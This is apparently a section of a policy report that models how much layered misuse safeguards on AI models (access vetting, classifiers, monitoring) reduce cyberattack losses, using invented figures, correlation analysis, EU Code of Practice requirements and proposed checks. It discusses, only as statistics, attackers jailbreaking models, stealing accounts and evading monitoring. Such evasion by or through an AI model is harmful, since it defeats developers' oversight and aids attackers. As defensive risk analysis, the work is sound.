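In the running example, the access restriction alone prevented 40% of the AI-added loss, classifiers alone 70%, and monitoring alone 30%. These shares total 140%, so they can't simply be added. The safeguards stop some of the same attackers, and some attackers switch to another model when stopped. A combined estimate has to count each attacker once and then allow for switching.

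The following formula does this. It is an illustration, not an established method:

share of AI-added loss prevented = [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)] × (1 − *d* × *q*)

The part in square brackets is the share of attackers that the safeguards stop on the protected model. The last part is how much of that benefit remains after substitution.

| Input | Meaning | Value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Share of attackers denied access | 0.5 |
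| *b* | Share of those with access whom classifiers stop | 0.7 |
| *m* | Share of the remaining attackers whom monitoring stops | 0.3 |
| *d* | Share of stopped attackers who switch to a substitute | 0.8 |
| *q* | The substitute's uplift as a share of the protected model's | 0.6 |

The values of *b*, *m* and *q* come from the running example, and the other two are new. The 40% figure for the access restriction was based on the assumption that vetting kept every group out and that every group then switched. Here, half the groups get in, perhaps with stolen accounts, and a fifth of those that the safeguards stop do not switch.

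Out of 100 groups, 50 get access, 15 of those get past the classifiers, and an average of 10.5 also avoid a ban. The safeguards therefore stop 89.5% of misuse on the protected model. But about 72 of the stopped groups switch to a substitute that gives them 60% as much help, equivalent to 43 groups with full help. Adding the 10.5 groups still using the protected model leaves 53.5% of the AI-added loss, so the safeguards prevent 46.5% of it.

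In dollars, they prevent $46.5m of the $100m that AI adds, and the total expected loss falls from $200m to $153.5m a year.

Even perfect safeguards would prevent only 52% of the AI-added loss, because 80% of the groups would still switch to the substitute and get 60% of the help. Improving this model's safeguards would therefore add little. If the developer halved the number of groups that get past all three safeguards, the share of loss prevented would rise by less than three percentage points. It would rise by seven points if the substitute gave 50% of the help instead of 60%.

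The value of *q* depends on how far substitutes lag behind. With the assumed 20% of earlier uplift, a four-month lag gives a result of 37% and a seven-month lag gives 51%. If substitutes gave no useful help before they caught up, the same lags would give 42% and 60%.

The cost to defenders must still be subtracted from the saving. If safeguards make victims 4% more vulnerable, as in the example of delayed repairs, the remaining loss of $153.5m rises by $6.1m and the net saving falls to about $40m. If vetted access halved that effect, the cost would be $3.1m. Vulnerability would have to rise by about 30% before the safeguards did more harm than good.

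### What each safeguard adds to the others

A safeguard's value depends on which others are already in place. The table shows the formula's result for each combination, using the same invented inputs.

| Safeguards in place | Misuse stopped on the model | AI-added loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction only | 50% | 26% |
| Classifiers only | 70% | 36% |
| Monitoring only | 30% | 16% |
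| Classifiers and monitoring | 79% | 41% |
| Access restriction and monitoring | 65% | 34% |
| Access restriction and classifiers | 85% | 44% |
| All three | 89.5% | 46.5% |

Monitoring prevents $16m of losses a year on its own, but only about $2m when the other two safeguards are already in place. A developer that used the $16m figure to justify its monitoring budget would overstate the benefit of keeping monitoring. The $2m figure understates that benefit, because monitoring is also how a developer discovers that its classifiers have stopped working.

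The row for classifiers and monitoring also applies to a developer that sells a public version of its restricted model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Anyone can open an account for the public version, so *a* is close to zero and the safeguards prevent about 41%.

### When safeguards fail together

The standard way to combine layered defences is to multiply the shares that get past each safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for the probability that an attack gets through several layers, and criticises the field for recommending layers without quantifying how much each one helps. The rule is correct only if the layers fail independently.

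If safeguards fail independently, three layers that each let through a tenth of attackers together let through one in 1,000. A fourth such layer reduces that to one in 10,000, which offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly finds, using simple models, that small improvements in layered defences can hold off exponential growth in the number of independent attackers.

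Evidence from software is less encouraging. Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program to the same specification, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. Combining five versions by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

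Safeguards on AI models seem to share this problem. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), an earlier study of stacked jailbreak defences found that every measurable pair tended to fail together, mostly because some attacks were harder to stop than others.

The most likely common cause of failure for these safeguards is a skilled attacker. A group that can steal a vetted account and get past a classifier probably also knows how to avoid attention. Suppose monitoring stops only 10% of the groups that reach it, instead of 30%. The number of groups that get past every safeguard then rises from 10.5 to 13.5 in 100, but the share of loss prevented falls only from 46.5% to 45%.

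In the worst case, the access restriction and monitoring stop only groups that the classifiers would have stopped anyway. The three safeguards together then stop 70%, the same as classifiers alone, and prevent 36% of the AI-added loss. In the best case, the safeguards fail on entirely different groups, so together they stop everyone and prevent 52% of the loss. The result must lie between these two values as long as each safeguard would stop the same share of all attackers on its own. Correlation matters much more when attackers have no substitute, because the share of loss prevented would then fall from 89.5% to 70% in the worst case.

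Clymer and colleagues instead add up the time an attacker loses to each safeguard, including delays from bans, and then estimate how many attackers would continue. This directly accounts for one cause of correlation between safeguard failures, since a patient attacker is more likely to outlast each safeguard.

In the invented case of 1,000 attackers, classifiers delayed the attack by two weeks and prevented 70% of the added harm. Suppose bans alone delayed it by one week, to three weeks in total, and 600 people were willing to spend that long. Bans would then prevent 44% of the added harm. Multiplication gives 83% for the two safeguards together. But if 290 people are willing to spend the five weeks required with both, the safeguards stop 710 of the 900 added attackers, or 79%. The combined effect is smaller than 83% because people willing to spend four weeks are more patient than average,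 so fewer of them drop out in the fifth.

Adding up time makes fewer assumptions about independence, but it requires knowing what share of attackers would persist for any given length of time, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out substitution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a third approach, an attack tree or causal graph that weights each outcome by the joint probability of the steps leading to it. This approach can represent almost any dependence between safeguards if someone can estimate the joint probabilities.

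### Skilled attackers and partial help

The formula uses the number of attackers, but losses depend on which attackers they are. Suppose again that 10 strong groups account for 82% of the AI-added loss and 90 weak groups for 18%, and that the safeguards work much better on the weak groups. The figures below are invented and average almost exactly 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 across the 100 groups, as before.

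| | 90 weak groups | 10 strong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Denied access | 54% | 10% |
| Stopped by classifiers | 74% | 30% |
| Stopped by monitoring | 32% | 10% |
| Stopped by any of the three | 92% | 43% |

The safeguards now stop 87% of all groups, almost as many as before. But those groups account for only 52% of the AI-added loss, and after substitution the safeguards prevent 27% of that loss, down from 46.5%. If all ten strong groups switched to a substitute, the figure would be about 23%. This error is far larger than the one from assuming that monitoring is independent, and a developer that reports only the share of accounts or requests it stops could miss it.

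The formula also treats help from the protected model as all or nothing, but a group may get useful code before a ban, or get an answer from a weaker model after a block. If groups that are stopped and do not switch still keep 20% of the uplift, the share prevented falls to 43%.

The estimate also errs in the other direction, because groups that get past all the safeguards lose time doing so. If they lose 30% of their uplift this way, the safeguards prevent about three percentage points more. The correction can't be much larger for groups that can switch to the substitute, because a group that lost more than 40% of its uplift would do better by switching.

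### From single values to ranges

The 46.5% figure is far more precise than its five invented inputs justify. An analyst can first address this with a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time and keeping the rest fixed. The ranges in the table are also invented.

| Input | Range | Loss prevented at the low end | Loss prevented at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, denied access | 0.2 to 0.8 | 43% | 50% |
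| *b*, stopped by classifiers | 0.5 to 0.9 | 43% | 50% |
| *m*, stopped by monitoring | 0.1 to 0.5 | 45% | 48% |
| *d*, switch to a substitute | 0.6 to 1 | 57% | 36% |
| *q*, substitute's uplift | 0.3 to 0.9 | 68% | 25% |

The two substitution inputs matter most by a wide margin. Developers have published results from many hours of red-teaming, which mainly inform *b*, but very little about what blocked attackers do next. Given these ranges, another thousand hours of testing a classifier would narrow the estimate less than a good study of what criminals can do with the next-best model. AISI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models are a start, although they measure ability on test tasks rather than success in real attacks.

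An analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, as for the baseline, to see how the uncertainties combine, which changing one input at a time can't show. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, the average is still 46.5%, and 90% of draws fall between about 22% and 68%.

However, the inputs may not vary independently. If the substitute is good, more attackers will probably switch to it, so *d* and *q* should be high or low together. If they were perfectly correlated, the range would widen to between about 13% and a little over 70%. The range in dollars is wider still, because the analyst multiplies the share by an AI-added loss that is also uncertain.

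Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply the same approach to the risk that AI adds, using ranges from experts. The experts disagree widely, especially on quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues also warn that simple ways of combining probabilities in safety cases often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

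Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each combination of linked values. With a network, an analyst can use one piece of evidence to update several inputs consistently. If a red team found a jailbreak that left no suspicious pattern in the logs, the analyst could lower the estimates for both classifiers and monitoring. However, each extra link requires more probability estimates, and including a poorly estimated link can be worse than omitting it.

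### Who has published an estimate?

No developer, regulator or institute appears to have published an estimate of how much safeguards reduce the expected loss from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Published work covers only parts of the calculation.

The closest work on cyber risk comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how much AI adds to the losses from each. They point out that developers who measure only a model's capabilities, and not the resulting risk, can't know how much their safeguards reduce that risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

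*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* goes further by including "release scalars". Setting their values would require independent audits of how often attackers defeat identity checks, bypass monitoring, jailbreak models and take over accounts. These rates are close to those needed to estimate *a*, *b* and *m*. However, the model estimates gross harm and sets the benefit of AI for defenders to zero, so it could not be used to subtract the harm caused by hindering them.

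The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that several firms model risk by mapping how AI could contribute to cyberattacks, then use the results to choose tests and safeguards. They can choose safeguards this way without estimating how much loss each one would prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

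### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring such an estimate. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

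The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and requires signatories to assess risks including large-scale cyberattacks, estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirements for modelling and estimating risk a major advance over current company practice.

The most relevant requirement is that the report a developer sends to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". This means testers have tried to draw out everything the model can do. The formula estimates roughly the difference between these two risks, though the comparison need not include substitution or the cost to defenders.

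Developers can meet the requirement without giving numbers. The chapter accepts a score such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damages in euros. If a developer rated the risk as critical without safeguards and moderate with them, a regulator would know the direction of the effect but could not calculate the share of loss prevented or compare it with another developer's.

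Developers also have to test their safeguards under attack. They must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far attackers have got around them, and how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for these uncertainties. For their most capable models, they generally update the report every six months, which is about as long as the lag that determines *q*.

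Developers have to publish a summary of the results only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Some may therefore have given the AI Office an estimate that outsiders can't check.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

The most direct check is an experiment. A developer introducing a new classifier could randomly divide its accounts into groups, switch the classifier on for another group each month, and compare misuse between protected and unprotected accounts. The Code gives gradual expansion of access as an example of a safeguard, and developers already release some models in stages. They would also need to randomize the order in which groups receive the classifier and measure misuse independently of it, such as by later reviewing a sample of logs from both protected and unprotected accounts.

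Attackers who move between the groups would distort the result. Suppose 100 attacks would normally come from each half of the accounts, and the classifier stops 40 of those in the protected half. If 20 of the blocked attackers carry out their attacks from new accounts in the other half, the developer counts 60 attacks in the protected half and 120 in the other. The developer would conclude that the classifier halves the number of attacks, when the classifier stops 40% in the protected half and has so far reduced the total by only 10%.

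Serious attacks are also rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, a developer would need about 150 attacks in the unprotected group and 105 in an equally large protected one. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes far fewer intrusions than that. A developer could count cruder misuse instead, such as requests for malware, but a classifier that reduces these requests might not reduce successful attacks.

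Leaving some accounts less protected is also hard to defend if the developer already has good evidence that the classifier works. It may be easier to justify when the developer lacks the computing power or staff to protect everyone at once.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only the effects on one developer's model. A blocked attacker would count as a success for the safeguards even after switching to an open-weight model. An unplanned interruption, such as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in 2026, could in principle reveal more, because researchers could look for a fall in total attacks. But other models remained available, and a small change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

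### Sharing records of incidents

Developers would have to share records to follow attackers from one model to another. If several of them compared technical indicators from banned accounts, they could see how many blocked groups turned up on another developer's model within, say, a month. This would give a lower bound for *d*, since the shared records would miss groups that run an open-weight model on their own computers. Insurers' and victims' records of losses would help show whether the blocked groups were the ones that cause serious damage.

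Overlapping records can also help estimate how many attacks nobody has found. Suppose a developer knows of 60 AI-assisted attacks, an insurer has independently identified 50, and ten appear on both lists. The developer has found a fifth of the insurer's cases. If it has also found a fifth of all cases, there were about 300, of which about 200 are on neither list. This would be an underestimate if conspicuous attacks were more likely to appear on both lists, which seems probable.

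Experts support sharing of this kind. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. They rated reporting incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the type of risk. These ratings are expert opinions, not measurements of how well the measures work.

The EU Code would supply some of the records. When a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it normally has five days to send a first report to the AI Office. The reports must cover the dates of the incident, the harm, the model's role and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These data are much better than those in most published cases. However, a developer that investigates thoroughly will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a regulator comparing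 totals could easily mistake the more careful developer for the more dangerous one.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest check to run because they need no access to a developer's systems. Forecasters commit to a number in advance, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about future financial losses from cybercrime. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 participants about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026.

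A common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. One rare event is weak evidence of who was right, so a useful test needs dozens of questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. A question about AI-enabled attacks also needs a rule for deciding whether the attacker used AI.

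Murray, Barrett and colleagues see it as an advantage that numerical estimates can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals barely change, the modelers know they have to revise it.

A correct forecast of total losses, however, could not confirm the estimate for safeguards. In the running example, the forecast with safeguards is $153.5m a year, before the cost to defenders. Losses of exactly that amount would fit equally well with a baseline of $100m and safeguards that prevent 46.5% of the losses AI adds, or a baseline of $53.5m and safeguards that prevent nothing.

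Forecasters could separate these cases by predicting losses with and without a particular safeguard. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, unless the developer introduces the safeguard in stages and forecasters predict the difference between the groups with and without it. They could also forecast individual inputs, such as when an open-weight model will match a restricted one on a fixed set of cyber tasks. The answer would bear directly on *q* and would usually be known within a year.

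Any of these checks, like the uplift trials, can be out of date by the time it is finished. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* warns that AI's cyber capabilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them.
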